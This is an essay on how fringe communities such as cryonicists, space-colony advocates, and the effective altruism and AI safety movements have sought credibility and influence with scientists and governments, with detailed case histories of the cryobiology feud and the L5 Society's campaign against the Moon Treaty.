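# How Fringe Intellectual Communities Become Credible Policy Advisors: From Cryonics and Space Colonies to AI Safety

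## The communities, and what it takes to be heard by governments

A fringe intellectual community is a group whose central claims, true or not, are not taken seriously by the relevant experts or officials at the time. Since the 1960s, several such communities have asked scientists and governments to act on strange-sounding ideas about the future: that medicine may one day revive the frozen dead, that people could live in orbiting cities, that machines could build things atom by atom, and that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control. Most got press coverage, but few got a say in policy. The AI safety community, meaning the researchers and advocates concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, gained more influence than most, enough to attract opponents.

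In September 2026 the US Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Hardly any voters are likely to have known of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse*, a survey of about 5,600 US adults in early 2025, found that 12% claimed to have heard of EA, but estimated genuine awareness at 1–2% at most. The attacks have presumably raised that figure since. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) links the government's hostility to the movement's part in shaping and funding AI safety work, which had put some of its supporters at odds with President Trump's push for faster AI development.

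### Six communities with many of the same people

Cryonicists preserve the newly dead at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The practice began in the 1960s. The historian Patrick McCray recounts in *California Dreamin'* how it reached the front pages in January 1967, when Californian enthusiasts froze James Bedford, a 73-year-old former psychology professor. Fifty years later, cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people, according to Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a 2017 study of how young fields grow or fail to grow.

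Space settlement advocates followed Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist. In the autumn of 1969, O'Neill asked an undergraduate seminar whether the surface of a planet was the right place for an expanding technological civilisation, and decided that it was not. A first small conference followed in 1974. Two admirers then started the L5 Society, named after a point in space where gravitational forces balance and a colony could stay in place.

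The promoters of molecular nanotechnology wanted machines that place individual atoms. K. Eric Drexler set out the idea in a scientific journal in 1981. In 1986 he and Christine Peterson, who were then married, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto to prepare for the technology. Both had come from space advocacy and the L5 Society.

Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. They began organising in the late 1980s, but many of their ideas were already circulating. In the 1970s, the psychologist and psychedelic drug advocate Timothy Leary was promoting "space migration, intelligence increase, life extension" as a single package. The rationalists, who formed in the 2000s around what became the website LessWrong, care about reasoning well and about the dangers of advanced AI. They treat those dangers as an existential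 risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

Effective altruism is the youngest of the six. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Malaria prevention and farm animals were early causes. AI became a major cause among longtermists, who think present decisions should give heavy weight to effects on the far future. Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

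People who moved between these groups brought lessons about tactics with them. Drexler and Peterson first recruited for Foresight among space enthusiasts, but they did not want another L5. Jim Bennett, a space entrepreneur who helped them, told McCray that they had drawn lessons from L5 and wanted something less like a mass movement. O'Neill was careful to keep his distance from Leary. Being associated with other odd ideas could have made it harder for him to get a hearing for his own.

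The communities also have similar members. More than two-thirds of L5's members were under 35, most were single men, and about 70% had college degrees. Forlini cites a 2024 survey which found that effective altruists were 32 years old on average, 69% male and highly educated. L5 never had more than about 5,000 members. A group like that can write books, run conferences and supply clever young staff, but it cannot deliver many votes, so it has to gain influence mostly by persuading people who already have it.

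### Who gets to be an expert

The first obstacle is usually other scientists. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) called it boundary work when scientists mark some people and claims as outside science. Philosophers had long looked for a property that distinguishes all science from pseudoscience. Gieryn, a sociologist, instead studied how scientists draw the line in practice, and found that they draw it in different places depending on whom they want to keep out.

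One of Gieryn's cases is phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull, and until at least 1820 the public regarded their leading figures as legitimate scientists. The city's anatomists and their allies complained that phrenologists had religious and political ambitions that corrupted their judgement, held theories too vague to fail a test, and bypassed experts by appealing to public opinion. George Combe, the most vocal phrenologist, did tell audiences to observe nature for themselves because, he said, the experts had already made up their minds. The anatomists won, and Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic. The Edinburgh School of Arts refused to let phrenologists use its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused to have a phrenological section. Established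 scientists later adopted some phrenological ideas.

Gieryn explains the exclusion largely by what the anatomists stood to lose, including reputation and authority over the study of the mind. But there were also good reasons to doubt phrenology. When the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments that seemed to contradict one of Combe's hypotheses, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science and that exact measurements were irrelevant. Scientists can have selfish reasons for excluding a group and still be right about it. The hostility of experts is therefore weak evidence that an outsider is ahead of the times, even when the outsider invokes Galileo, as Combe did.

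At the other end of the scale are the experts whom governments do consult. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expertise and international policy, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
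- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help
- standards for judging what counts as valid knowledge
- a common policy project

The members of an epistemic community do not need to agree on everything. For example, Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American specialists in nuclear arms control were several factions with enough common ground to unite against rivals.

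Cryonicists or rationalists could plausibly meet all four of Haas's criteria, but at the start they lacked the recognition required by the first half of the definition. The literature is of limited help in explaining how an unrecognised group acquires it. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that researchers had barely developed the concept since 1992 and had mostly studied groups of scientists, whose credentials nobody doubted. Recognition does not guarantee influence either. Haas notes that studies of American science policy had found only slight and passing influence by scientists, and that even experts who agree with each other may prevail only on questions that politicians are not fighting over.

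McCray coined the word visioneer for someone who promotes a radical technological future and backs it with engineering studies, a type between the crank and the recognised expert. Earlier writers had imagined space colonies, but O'Neill, the model visioneer, worked out the structure, energy supply and ecology. He estimated that the first colony would cost about $30 billion, when the Apollo programme had cost about $25 billion. The estimate relied on several optimistic assumptions, including NASA's own cost projections, but it was specific enough for critics to check. Visioneers mostly worked outside the research grant system, on money from entrepreneurs, foundations and curious citizens. This freed them from peer review but denied them the respectability that federal money brings.

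### Five signs of influence

"Influence" is a vague word, and communities tend to claim it on evidence as weak as a magazine cover. Five signs, ordered roughly by how hard they are to achieve, make such claims easier to check.

| Sign | What counts |
|---|---|
| Attention | Journalists cover the community's ideas, or polls register them |
| Access | Officials meet its members or take their testimony |
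| Posts | Members, or people it pays for, work in government and think tanks |
| Policy text | A law or public programme carries its demand |
| Durability | Its influence survives a scandal or a change of government |

People can notice a claim without noticing who makes it. Forlini cites a September 2026 poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, far more than the share who had known what EA was a year earlier. Policy text calls for similar caution, because a government may adopt a community's vocabulary, and even its favourite technology, but leave out what the community asked for.

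A group can also show one of these signs without the others. Combe, whom the university had shut out, successfully lobbied for rehabilitation programmes in prisons, on the theory that prisoners should train for work suited to the innate capacities that phrenologists claimed to feel on their heads. He got his ideas into policy text even though his science was wrong and the scientists around him had disowned him. A group can therefore gain standing with officials, meaning that they treat it as a source worth consulting, without having standing with scientists.

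American bioethics is an example of a community with a high score. In the 1960s a mixed group of theologians and philosophers began to work full-time on questions that doctors had regarded as their own. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% did. A 1983 survey found ethics committees in 4.3% of larger hospitals, and two years later 60% of hospitals had them. Bioethicists shaped early laws and court decisions that Open Philanthropy says still have an outsized effect.

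### Ways of getting a hearing

Since the 1960s, fringe communities have relied on eight main strategies, usually several at once. Most used popular books first, because an author needs nobody's permission to write one. O'Neill's *The High Frontier* (1977) and Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) were both written for general readers. Credentials work more slowly, but they can get a Princeton professor a hearing for a plan for orbiting cities that a hobbyist with the same plan would not get. Communities also restate their claims in the vocabulary of an established field, often with the help of a senior figure in that field.

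Other strategies aim at officials more directly. Powerful allies, such as a governor or a billionaire, can get a community access to officials, though the association may harm the allies. A community can also narrow its demands to the small part of its programme that an official could grant this year. It can fund posts for sympathetic people where decisions are made, or train the people already there. The American conservative legal movement did this with great success, and by 1990 some 40% of federal judges had attended the legal scholar Henry Manne's seminars in law and economics. Mass persuasion appeals to voters instead of officials. Plain warning means telling both voters and officials what the community believes, without softening it.

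Most of these strategies make it somewhat harder to be candid with officials and the public about beliefs that are likely to sound strange, but they need not involve lying. Gieryn describes how the physicist John Tyndall campaigned for public support of science in Victorian Britain. Against the clergy, Tyndall presented science as practical and tied to observable facts. Against the engineers, who had a better claim to practicality, he presented it as theoretical and as a form of high culture. Gieryn declines to call this dishonest, because science has both sides and Tyndall picked the one that suited the occasion. A fringe community that restates its case can offer the same defence if it believes the restated version, but the defence is weaker when the restatement leaves out what motivates the members.

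### Why success is hard to explain

Groups gain standing when events favour them. Haas observes that officials often look for outside expertise only after a crisis or shock, and a community that was campaigning at the time will tend to credit its own efforts. Backers of bioethics spent roughly $10–20 million on institutes, fellowships and a journal up to the end of the 1970s. But the field was also helped by heart transplants, the scandal of the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and a medical profession that did not want responsibility for the ethical questions. Baker, a historian whom Open Philanthropy quotes at length, points out that new medical technology was just as disruptive in Europe, where medical societies kept control of ethics and bioethicists remained second-tier authorities. That comparison suggests that the US profession's reluctance mattered a great deal. The money may still have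 been useful, since somebody had to be ready to take on the role.

The neoliberal economists are a harder case. Twenty-six thinkers met in 1938 to revive free-market ideas, and Friedrich Hayek later persuaded their successors to spend decades cultivating academics and journalists instead of chasing elections. In the 1970s, inflation and stagnation occurred together, the postwar currency system collapsed, and governments turned to the alternative the neoliberals had already developed. Luke Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy, suspects that the biggest single reason for their success may be that neoliberal policies benefited large companies and rich individuals, who could afford to promote them, although the usual explanation is the neoliberals' patience. Haas describes a school of thought that similarly holds that politicians defer to experts only when the advice serves ends they already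 have.

The claim itself may determine whether a community is heard. Muehlhauser found that cryonicists and nanotechnology promoters had made the same apparent mistakes: they courted the public before doing much technical work, and they disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who responded with boundary work. But Muehlhauser allows that doubts about whether the ideas could work at all may entirely explain their fields' slow growth, and calls the findings rough impressions. The study was not disinterested, because Open Philanthropy was looking for lessons it could apply to research on the risks of advanced AI, a field it was trying to build.

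Advocates can also influence events. Haas points out that experts can cause the shock themselves when a finding reaches the news and alarms both the public and politicians. This makes it harder to separate the effects of luck and effort, especially for AI, where some of the people who warned about the technology also worked at the companies building it.

Haas's contributors dealt with the problem by comparing the same officials before and after experts became active, and countries with and without an active expert group. The evidence on fringe communities is thinner, because there are only six here and they are not independent cases, having shared members, donors and lessons. The best evidence comes from moments when one thing changed and most others did not, as when a senior scientist took up a claim that outsiders had been making for years, or when officials funded an idea but excluded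 its originator.

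## Cryonics and its exclusion by cryobiologists, 1964 to today

Cryonicists store their dead in liquid nitrogen, at about −196°C, and accept that nobody can revive them today. They argue that the brain structures that hold a person's memories and character survive for some time after the heart stops, and that extreme cold can prevent further decay for as long as somebody keeps the tank full.

Cryobiologists study how cold affects living tissue, and they judge a preservation method by whether the sample still works after thawing. Some methods have passed this test. Three British researchers reported in 1949 that glycerol protects cells during freezing. The first successful pregnancy from frozen sperm came in 1953 and the first from frozen eggs in 1986, according to EBSCO. Cryonicists cannot test their patients this way because the technology to revive them does not exist yet.

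### A book, a freezing and a disaster

Robert Ettinger, who taught physics at a Michigan college, self-published *The Prospect of Immortality* in 1962, and Doubleday published it in 1964. The New York Times and Newsweek covered it, and Johnny Carson and David Frost invited Ettinger onto their talk shows, according to Bangor Daily News' *Robert Ettinger, founder of the cryonics movement, dies at 92* (2011). Ettinger knew that freezing damages the body but thought the damage was probably repairable. In a passage quoted in Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, he imagined "huge surgeon-machines, working 24 hours a day for decades or even centuries" to restore frozen brains.

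Some cryobiologists were friendly at first. Mike Darwin, a leading cryonicist, recounts in *Cold War* (1991) that Arthur Rowe, later one of the harshest critics of cryonics, gave practical advice by telephone in July 1968 while New York cryonicists were freezing their first patient. John Baust, a future president of the Society for Cryobiology, accepted research money from two Texan millionaires interested in cryonics. Darwin warns readers that he writes as one of the "generals" in a war, but he has little reason to invent early kindness from his opponents.

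The scientists who advised the Cryonics Society of California insisted that nobody be frozen until they had done research and published it. The society's president, Robert Nelson, was a 30-year-old television repairman who had not finished high school. In This American Life's *Mistakes Were Made*, Nelson recalls a call from James Bedford's son, whose father was dying of cancer and wanted to be frozen. Nelson called Ettinger, who said that nothing would do more for cryonics than freezing the first man, and that they could always find new advisers. Bedford was frozen in January 1967, and Nelson lost every adviser the next day.

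Other cryobiologists similarly told Darwin's colleagues that they would have no quarrel with cryonicists who stopped freezing people and paid for basic research instead. The offer was probably genuine, since cryonicists remember it. But many cryonicists were old or ill and would have died without being frozen if they had waited for the research.

Despite the publicity, Nelson's society had no permanent storage and hardly any money. It still went on freezing members who had left almost nothing to pay for it. For a while Nelson kept three bodies on dry ice in a mortician's garage. In 1969 he and the mortician, Joseph Klockgether, had a welder cut open a capsule built for one person, and they spent most of a night fitting four bodies into it. The capsule went into a vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, near Los Angeles. Its vacuum pumps kept burning out in the heat, and Nelson eventually let the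 four bodies thaw in secret while he was still promoting cryonics on television. A second capsule, which held three bodies including a young girl's, also failed.

R. Michael Perry, a cryonicist who reconstructed these cases from records and interviews, counts nine people whose bodies thawed at Chatsworth. He found that Bedford's was the only one of 17 documented freezings up to 1973 that lasted, because his family had taken the body away (Perry, 1992). In most of the other cases, relatives were supposed to keep paying but stopped.

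Several families sued. The newsletter Cryonics (1981) reported that the case closed on 5 June 1981 with awards of $928,594 against Nelson and Klockgether, partly for fraud. It also complained that careless wire stories implied that the offence was freezing people rather than letting them thaw.

### How the cryobiologists closed ranks

Nine days after the case closed, the Society for Cryobiology opened its annual meeting in St Louis, and Darwin attended. A session chairman invited him to show about 15 people slides of a freezing. Rumours spread that the slides had shown severed heads, which Darwin denies, and the Society's officers worried about what would have happened if a reporter had been in the room. A sympathetic cryobiologist told Darwin that this episode turned the Society formally against cryonics.

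The timing suggests two other causes. One is the verdict itself, which made association with cryonics more damaging than ever. The other is an article Darwin wrote for Cryonics the following month, urging as many cryonicists as possible to join the Society. About half a dozen were already members, and he said it should be possible to double or triple that number. Only 61 members had come to St Louis, so if the officers read the article, they could reasonably have expected cryonicists to become a visible part of the membership. In September Harold Meryman, the Society's president, circulated a draft policy on "cadaver freezing", which said that encouraging people to spend tens of thousands of dollars on it "borders more on fraud than either faith or science".

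The pressure had begun more than ten years earlier. These are the main steps in Darwin's account, with the evidence for each:

| When | What cryobiologists did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By early 1970 | Pressed colleagues to resign from the cryonicists' scientific advisory board | Armand Karow, one of those advisers, in conversation |
| Late 1970s | Threatened a maker of storage vessels with a boycott unless it stopped supplying cryonicists | An anonymous manager at the company |
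| April 1980 | Urged California's funeral regulator to investigate cryonics groups and halt their activities | The letter, by Maxim Persidsky, which a cryonicist obtained under a freedom of information law |
| 1981 | Threatened an organ researcher with dismissal for being a cryonicist | An account of an unnamed researcher |
| October 1981 | Refused membership to a cryonics research group | Meryman's letter |
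| September 1982 | Adopted a bylaw against cryonicists | The bylaws |
| June 1985 | Refused to publish two abstracts by cryonicists | The board's minutes |

The formal steps are well documented, but the evidence for the threats is weaker. The boycott would have done the most practical damage. Darwin says the company gave in, and that cryonicists had no reliable commercial source of whole-body vessels for nearly a decade. The evidence on blocked promotions is weaker still. Karow believed that an association with cryonics had kept him off the editorial board of the Society's journal.

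The bylaw let the governors, by a two-thirds vote, reject applicants and suspend or expel members for conduct they thought harmful to the Society. The Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995) list promoting "any practice or application of freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation" as such conduct. Members had overwhelmingly approved the bylaw in a postal ballot, which the Society held only because a cryonicist member objected to passing it at a meeting without a quorum.

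In 1989 the Society's vice-president, James Southard, said on Larry King's television show that it had no rule against cryonicists and would exclude nobody who did bona fide science. The bylaw left the governors some discretion, but the 1985 case makes Southard's assurance hard to believe. Cryonicists had presented work on cooling dogs and replacing their blood, which other researchers also studied. The Society's president and treasurer both defended the paper, and its authors agreed to leave out their institution and funders. The board still voted ten to none against publication, with one abstention, on the grounds that publishing the paper would be "detrimental to the Society".

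The cryobiologists' side survives mainly in letters that cryonicists later published. Within a year of that vote, Peter Mazur, a director, told the Society's lawyer that he thought cryonics had no scientific validity, disliked its practitioners charging money, and feared that association with cryonics would damage a legitimate field and the careers of people in it. Some younger members were already talking about leaving. Mazur worried most about known cryonicists who submitted scientifically adequate work, and much less about people who believed in cryonics privately. The rule was therefore meant mainly to protect the Society from embarrassment, and only partly to keep out poor research.

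The Society had some reason for this. It had only about 300 members, and people who wanted to know about freezing the dead often contacted it first. David Pegg, a leading organ researcher, complained that the press ignored serious work in favour of the "cadaver freezers". Some cryobiologists also disliked the goal itself. Meryman wrote in 1978 that the idea of preserving people by freezing was "mischievous in the extreme", and that success would do society far more harm than good.

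### Ice damage and the hope of repair

The cryobiologists were right on the main scientific point, that freezing severely damages organs. When tissue cools slowly, ice forms between the cells first and draws water out of them. The cells shrink, and the remaining fluid becomes a concentrated mixture of salts and any protective chemical the researchers have added. Either the ice or the concentrated fluid could cause the damage.

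Pegg described experiments at St Louis that separated the damage caused by ice from the damage caused by concentrated glycerol and salt. He loaded rabbit kidneys with glycerol and cooled them to −7°C, just above their freezing point, and this cooling did some damage. Kidneys that he then froze at −25°C for an hour were grossly injured and failed a basic test of function. He cooled a third group to −25°C while raising the glycerol and salt to the concentrations that freezing would have produced, which kept ice from forming. These kidneys did not do significantly worse than those cooled only to −7°C, so ice was the main cause of the freezing damage. Gregory Fahy, another cryobiologist, reported that the kidney's filtering units were hard to recognise under the electron microscope after freezing.

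The brain may also be damaged before freezing starts. Persidsky told the funeral regulator that cells release enzymes soon after death and digest themselves. Critics add that nobody has demonstrated revival. Inside Science's *Preserving Bodies in a Deep Freeze* (2017) quotes the neuroscientist Michael Hendricks, who called revival an "abjectly false hope". It also cites Barry Fuller, a specialist in low-temperature medicine, who said that preserving a human organ well enough to transplant would be a major first step towards proving the concept, and that researchers could not yet do it.

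Cryonicists have a decent answer on the speed of decay. Darwin cites a 1972 study in which the sacs that hold those enzymes were mostly intact four hours after researchers had poisoned the cells. He also cites animal experiments in which brains recovered some function after an hour without blood flow. Cryonicists were sometimes better informed than their critics, too. On Australian television in 1990, Alan Trounson, an eminent fertility scientist, insisted that ice would form inside a patient's brain cells even with slow cooling. Darwin said that it would not, and a review by Mazur supports him. Being right about this helps cryonics less than it seems to, because ice outside the cells was enough to ruin the kidneys in Pegg's experiments.

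Cryonicists and cryobiologists disagree mainly about repair. Cryonicists say that damage is fatal only if it destroys the information about how the brain was arranged, since a sufficiently advanced technology could use any surviving information to rebuild it. In *The case for cryonics*, Moen (2015) appeals to future nanorobotics and concludes that the chance of success is small but not negligible. Darwin adds that demanding proof first makes no sense, because people who are already dead have nothing to lose. Cryobiologists who say "never" are going beyond their evidence, because knowing about freezing injury doesn't allow them to predict what machines might do in 200 years. But no one has shown that the relevant information survives in a typical patient, who may have waited hours for treatment. Nothing cryobiologists have measured rules out a small chance of success, but this is little support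 for cryonics, since the same is true of many ideas that will never work.

### Vitrification and a softer line

Cryonicists' best technical hope came from inside cryobiology. At the St Louis meeting, Fahy, who worked in Meryman's laboratory at the Red Cross, proposed storing organs in liquid nitrogen without freezing them. The method, vitrification, uses so much protective chemical that the fluid in the tissue hardens into a glass before ice crystals can form. The chemicals are toxic at high concentrations, and Fahy's research had identified this toxicity as a principal cause of injury. Large vitrified organs also tend to crack as they cool. According to Wikipedia, the cracking is worse in bigger tissues and at lower temperatures, and therefore in whole human bodies.

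Fahy could pursue this openly because surgeons need banks of organs for transplant, a purpose that nobody finds macabre. Cryonics companies also adopted the technique. The work later led to Fahy and Robert McIntyre, of the company 21st Century Medicine, winning the Brain Preservation Foundation's small-animal prize in 2016. A prize for a pig's brain followed in 2018, as Cryonics (2019) records. Both prizes were for preserving the brain's fine structure, and neither brain came back to life. McIntyre and Fahy's method fixes the tissue with a toxic chemical before cooling it, so a future doctor could not simply thaw the brain and restart it. The prizes support the claim that a laboratory can preserve structure under ideal conditions, which is only one step in the cryonicists' argument.

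The Society for Cryobiology dropped the clause on freezing the dead in December 2017. In its 2018 position statement, which Darwin's article now reproduces, the Society calls cryonics a matter of personal choice and "an act of speculation or hope, not science". It says the knowledge needed to revive a preserved mammal does not exist and can come only from patient research in cryobiology and medicine. Alcor (2018), the Arizona cryonics organisation that now stores Bedford's body, ran a headline in its magazine describing the Society as "no longer openly hostile". The description is roughly accurate, because the Society had stopped treating cryonicists as a threat but had not accepted their claim.

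Cryonicists have also tried to gain credibility from the support of individual scientists. Biostasis' *Scientists’ Open Letter on Cryonics* calls the practice a "legitimate science-based endeavor" and lists signatories from MIT, Harvard and Cambridge, who speak only for themselves. The organization's name is part of the same effort, since some advocates now use "biostasis" to group cryonics with organ banking. But *The stakes of deathlessness*, published by TORCH, Oxford's humanities centre, still describes the case for cryonics as isolated from established disciplines such as cryobiology.

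### Sixty years of attention

Cryonicists have plenty of attention, the first of the five signs of influence, but almost none of the other four. They gained no public programme and no recorded posts in government. In 1978 one of them proposed a national institute of low-temperature biology to pursue human suspended animation. Meryman, whose support would have been useful, called it unjustified.

Officials have mostly met cryonicists in court, with mixed results. In 1990 a California judge ruled that the state could not refuse death certificates and permits for people who wanted to be frozen, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. Another judge refused that year to let the cryonicist Thomas Donaldson start the procedure before death, because allowing it would have been "a giant step" beyond existing law, according to Reason's *Cold Comfort*. Michigan licensed Ettinger's Cryonics Institute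 as a cemetery in 2004, which stopped it from preparing bodies on its own, and reversed the decision eight years later. In 2016 the High Court in England let a mother arrange cryonics for her dying 14-year-old daughter against the father's wishes. The favourable rulings let people decide what happens to their own or a relative's remains, but do not commit any government to the view that revival might work.

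It is hard to say how much the cryobiologists contributed to this failure. Darwin blames them for slow growth and lost lives, and Open Philanthropy thought the feud might have done some harm. But the bylaw came 15 years after Bedford was frozen, when cryonics had already lost its first advisers and nearly all its early patients. Removing the bylaw has not led to a surge in membership either. The movement had about 500 members in the United States around 1990, and the Cryonics Institute alone now has about 2,300 worldwide, 278 of them already in storage.

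## Space settlement advocates and asteroid hunters in Washington, 1974 to today

Space settlement advocates got much closer to government than cryonicists did. Gerard O'Neill went from a classroom exercise to testimony before Congress in six years, and the L5 Society helped keep the United States out of a treaty. But no government has built a space colony or seriously tried to. Over the same decades, astronomers worried about asteroid impacts asked Congress for much less and got most of it.

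### O'Neill's colony and its price

O'Neill tried for years to publish his space colony idea in a reviewed journal, but most editors and referees thought it too far out, according to *Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud, 1986), a history of the American pro-space movement. He lectured at universities instead. In May 1974 his first small conference, which three NASA officials attended, made the front page of the New York Times. The magazine Physics Today published his article that September.

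In *Space Colonization and Energy Supply to Earth*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, O'Neill (1975) described a first colony of 10,000 people living on the inner surface of a rotating shell of about half a million tons. Launching that much material from Earth would cost too much, so nearly all of it would come from the Moon, where launching a load into free space takes only a twentieth as much energy. A "mass driver", an electric track several miles long, would fling lunar soil off the surface in small buckets. Solar furnaces in space would turn the soil into metal, glass and oxygen. The colonists would then earn their living by building solar power stations that would orbit the Earth and beam energy down as microwaves.

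O'Neill added the power stations to his proposal only after the oil shortages of 1973–74, when officials badly wanted new sources of energy. The engineer Peter Glaser had proposed them in 1968. By January 1976, O'Neill was presenting his Senate testimony, *Power Satellite Construction from Lunar Surface Materials* (O'Neill, 1976), as further support for research into satellite power. This gave officials a reason to listen that did not depend on wanting to live in space.

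The campaign for space colonies went well at first. NASA gave O'Neill $25,000 for six months' work and sponsored summer studies of his ideas in 1975, 1976 and 1977. The astronomer Carl Sagan told the House that the engineering seemed "perfectly well worked out", though the project would be extremely expensive. The L-5 Society's *L-5 News* (November 1975) printed a subcommittee chairman's news release under the headline "House subcommittee calls for space colonization", but the release itself opened with a more general call for an expanded space programme.

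The estimated cost was rising, however. In May 1974 O'Neill put it at $31 billion. In July 1975 he told Congress that the colony would cost at most a few times as much as Apollo, which he put at $39 billion in 1975 dollars. A month later the first NASA summer study produced an estimate of $100 billion.

O'Neill's luck changed in 1977. The incoming Carter administration had little interest in new space ventures, and NASA cut his funding. After CBS's *60 Minutes* ran a report on O'Neill and his followers, Senator William Proxmire promised not one cent for "this nutty fantasy". Sympathetic members of Congress kept trying, without success:

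| Date | Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | A House resolution that looked ahead to self-sustaining communities in space | It never left committee |
| About 1978 | A National Science Foundation study of O'Neill's ideas | The appropriations committees refused the money |
| 1978 | $25 million for research on power satellites | It passed the House and died in the Senate |
| 1979 | A public corporation to finance space industry | It died after hearings |
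| 1980 | $5.5 million to continue the power satellite studies | A House appropriations committee killed it |

Stewart Nozette, a younger space scientist, thought O'Neill had failed to "work the system" and had assumed that a sound proof would be enough. That may be partly true, since O'Neill did irritate NASA officials. But better lobbying seems unlikely to have won support for a $100 billion project under a president who had ruled out anything on the scale of Apollo. The link with energy also became a weakness. Power stations had become the reason for building colonies, and in 1981 the National Academy of Sciences advised against spending anything on developing the stations for a decade.

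### The society O'Neill kept at arm's length

Keith and Carolyn Henson, who ran a small technology firm in Tucson, started the L5 Society in 1975 with O'Neill's approval. Its declared goal was to disband at a mass meeting in a space colony. It had 126 members that November and grew mainly by recruiting science fiction readers. McCray's essay put peak membership at about 5,000, which is probably too low. Michaud gives about 9,500 for 1984, and McCray's later blog post, *The Right(wing) Stuff* (2013), raised the peak to about 10,000.

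The society attracted people who embarrassed its leaders. Carolyn Henson remembered "space groupies" turning up at the office with everything they owned, and telling one of them that she could not turn a pool table into a starship. Keith Henson complained in the newsletter that such people gave the cause a bad name when they met journalists or officials. Yet that same year the newsletter ran an article by Timothy Leary, who had brought in some of the early members. O'Neill was avoiding Leary, and by 1976 he was keeping his distance from the Hensons too. In a 1984 interview he called them "those people in Arizona".

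Jerry Pournelle, a science fiction writer who became one of L5's leaders, thought the society's extremism was useful because it made more moderate space groups look respectable. It may have helped those groups, but it helped O'Neill less, since his own proposal was the extreme one. Michaud reports that L5 needed years to live down its early reputation.

### The Moon Treaty

L5's one clear political victory was over a little-known treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies, which a United Nations committee finished drafting in 1979. Article XI declared the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". Countries that joined would have to set up an international regime to govern mining once it was about to become feasible. One of the regime's purposes would be an "equitable sharing" of the benefits, with special consideration for developing countries and those that had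 contributed to exploring the Moon.

L5's leaders feared that these terms would scare off investors and restrict the freedom of future settlers. Keith Henson compared the treaty to fish setting the conditions for amphibians to colonise the land. The leaders knew they had no influence in Washington, so in August 1979 Carolyn Henson contacted Leigh Ratiner, a lawyer who had spent four years as the chief American negotiator on deep seabed resources. Ratiner was already lobbying against the seabed mining rules in the draft Law of the Sea treaty. He told her that defeating the Moon Treaty would cost about $100,000, and it ended up costing less. L5's board was divided over the fight, which Pournelle reportedly thought was hopeless, and another member, an international lawyer, supported the treaty.

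Ratiner (1979), in *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*, based his argument to the subcommittee on what "common heritage" had come to mean, not on the value of space colonies. The UN had applied the phrase to the deep seabed in 1970, and negotiators had since spelled out its meaning in detail. An international authority would control all seabed mining, and no company could mine without its permission. Its assembly would give every country one vote, and the few countries with mining technology would have no guaranteed seat on its council. No court could overrule its policy decisions. Ratiner predicted that the same words would lead to the same rules on the Moon.

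He also trained L5's volunteers. After a briefing, they explained the treaty to congressional staff in their offices, while other members telephoned and wrote letters. Two of the most energetic were Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson, who later promoted nanotechnology. Ratiner gave the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a draft letter to the Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance. In November 1979 the committee's senior Democrat and Republican, Frank Church and Jacob Javits, wrote to Vance urging him not to sign the treaty. The State Department suspended action on it, and several agencies began a joint review. L5 News' *UN Moon Treaty Falling to US Opposition Groups* (1982) reprinted a trade magazine article reporting that, by the end of 1981, officials in the new Reagan administration considered the treaty a "dead issue".

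*Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), an article in L5 News, said that anyone in Washington would give L5 all the credit for the government's hesitation over the Moon Treaty, but Ratiner's office had supplied the article. Thomas Heppenheimer, an early L5 activist, called the society "the tail on a very large dog". Michaud concludes that members of Congress opposed the treaty mainly because of the seabed. Ratiner's first ally, Congressman John Breaux, chaired a subcommittee on fisheries and already objected to parts of the law of the sea treaty.

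Other opponents had more influence than L5. Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* reported that leading aerospace companies had advertised against the treaty, though it said they were echoing doubts L5 had raised. The State Department was divided. Its spokesmen defended the agreement, but *Moon Treaty Update* (Henson, 1980) reported that opponents inside the department had started the review, and quoted an internal memorandum arguing that the United States had nothing to gain by signing. NASA's administrator called his own attitude "massive indifference".

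A second campaign in 1980 gives a better idea of L5's own strength. The society tried to save the power satellite studies, with Ratiner's help again and a telephone network of 500 to 700 volunteers. This time it was asking for money and had no ally as strong as the seabed miners, and it lost. That suggests the allies mattered most in the treaty fight. L5 did raise the alarm early, though, and Ratiner said he was more credible because he represented citizens with a principle instead of companies with an interest.

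L5 may have affected the timing more than the outcome. Even if President Carter had signed the treaty in 1980, it would have needed the Senate's consent, and Carolyn Henson could not find one member of Congress who publicly supported it. Reagan would probably have shelved it.

The treaty's supporters had a reasonable case. The law scholar Christol argued that it would serve American interests by giving mining an orderly legal basis, and denied that it banned mining before a later conference agreed on a regime. The State Department's legal adviser also denied that there was such a ban, and added that signing would not oblige the United States to accept whatever regime the conference produced. Jerry Grey, of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, warned that refusing to sign could make other countries less willing to cooperate with the United States in space.

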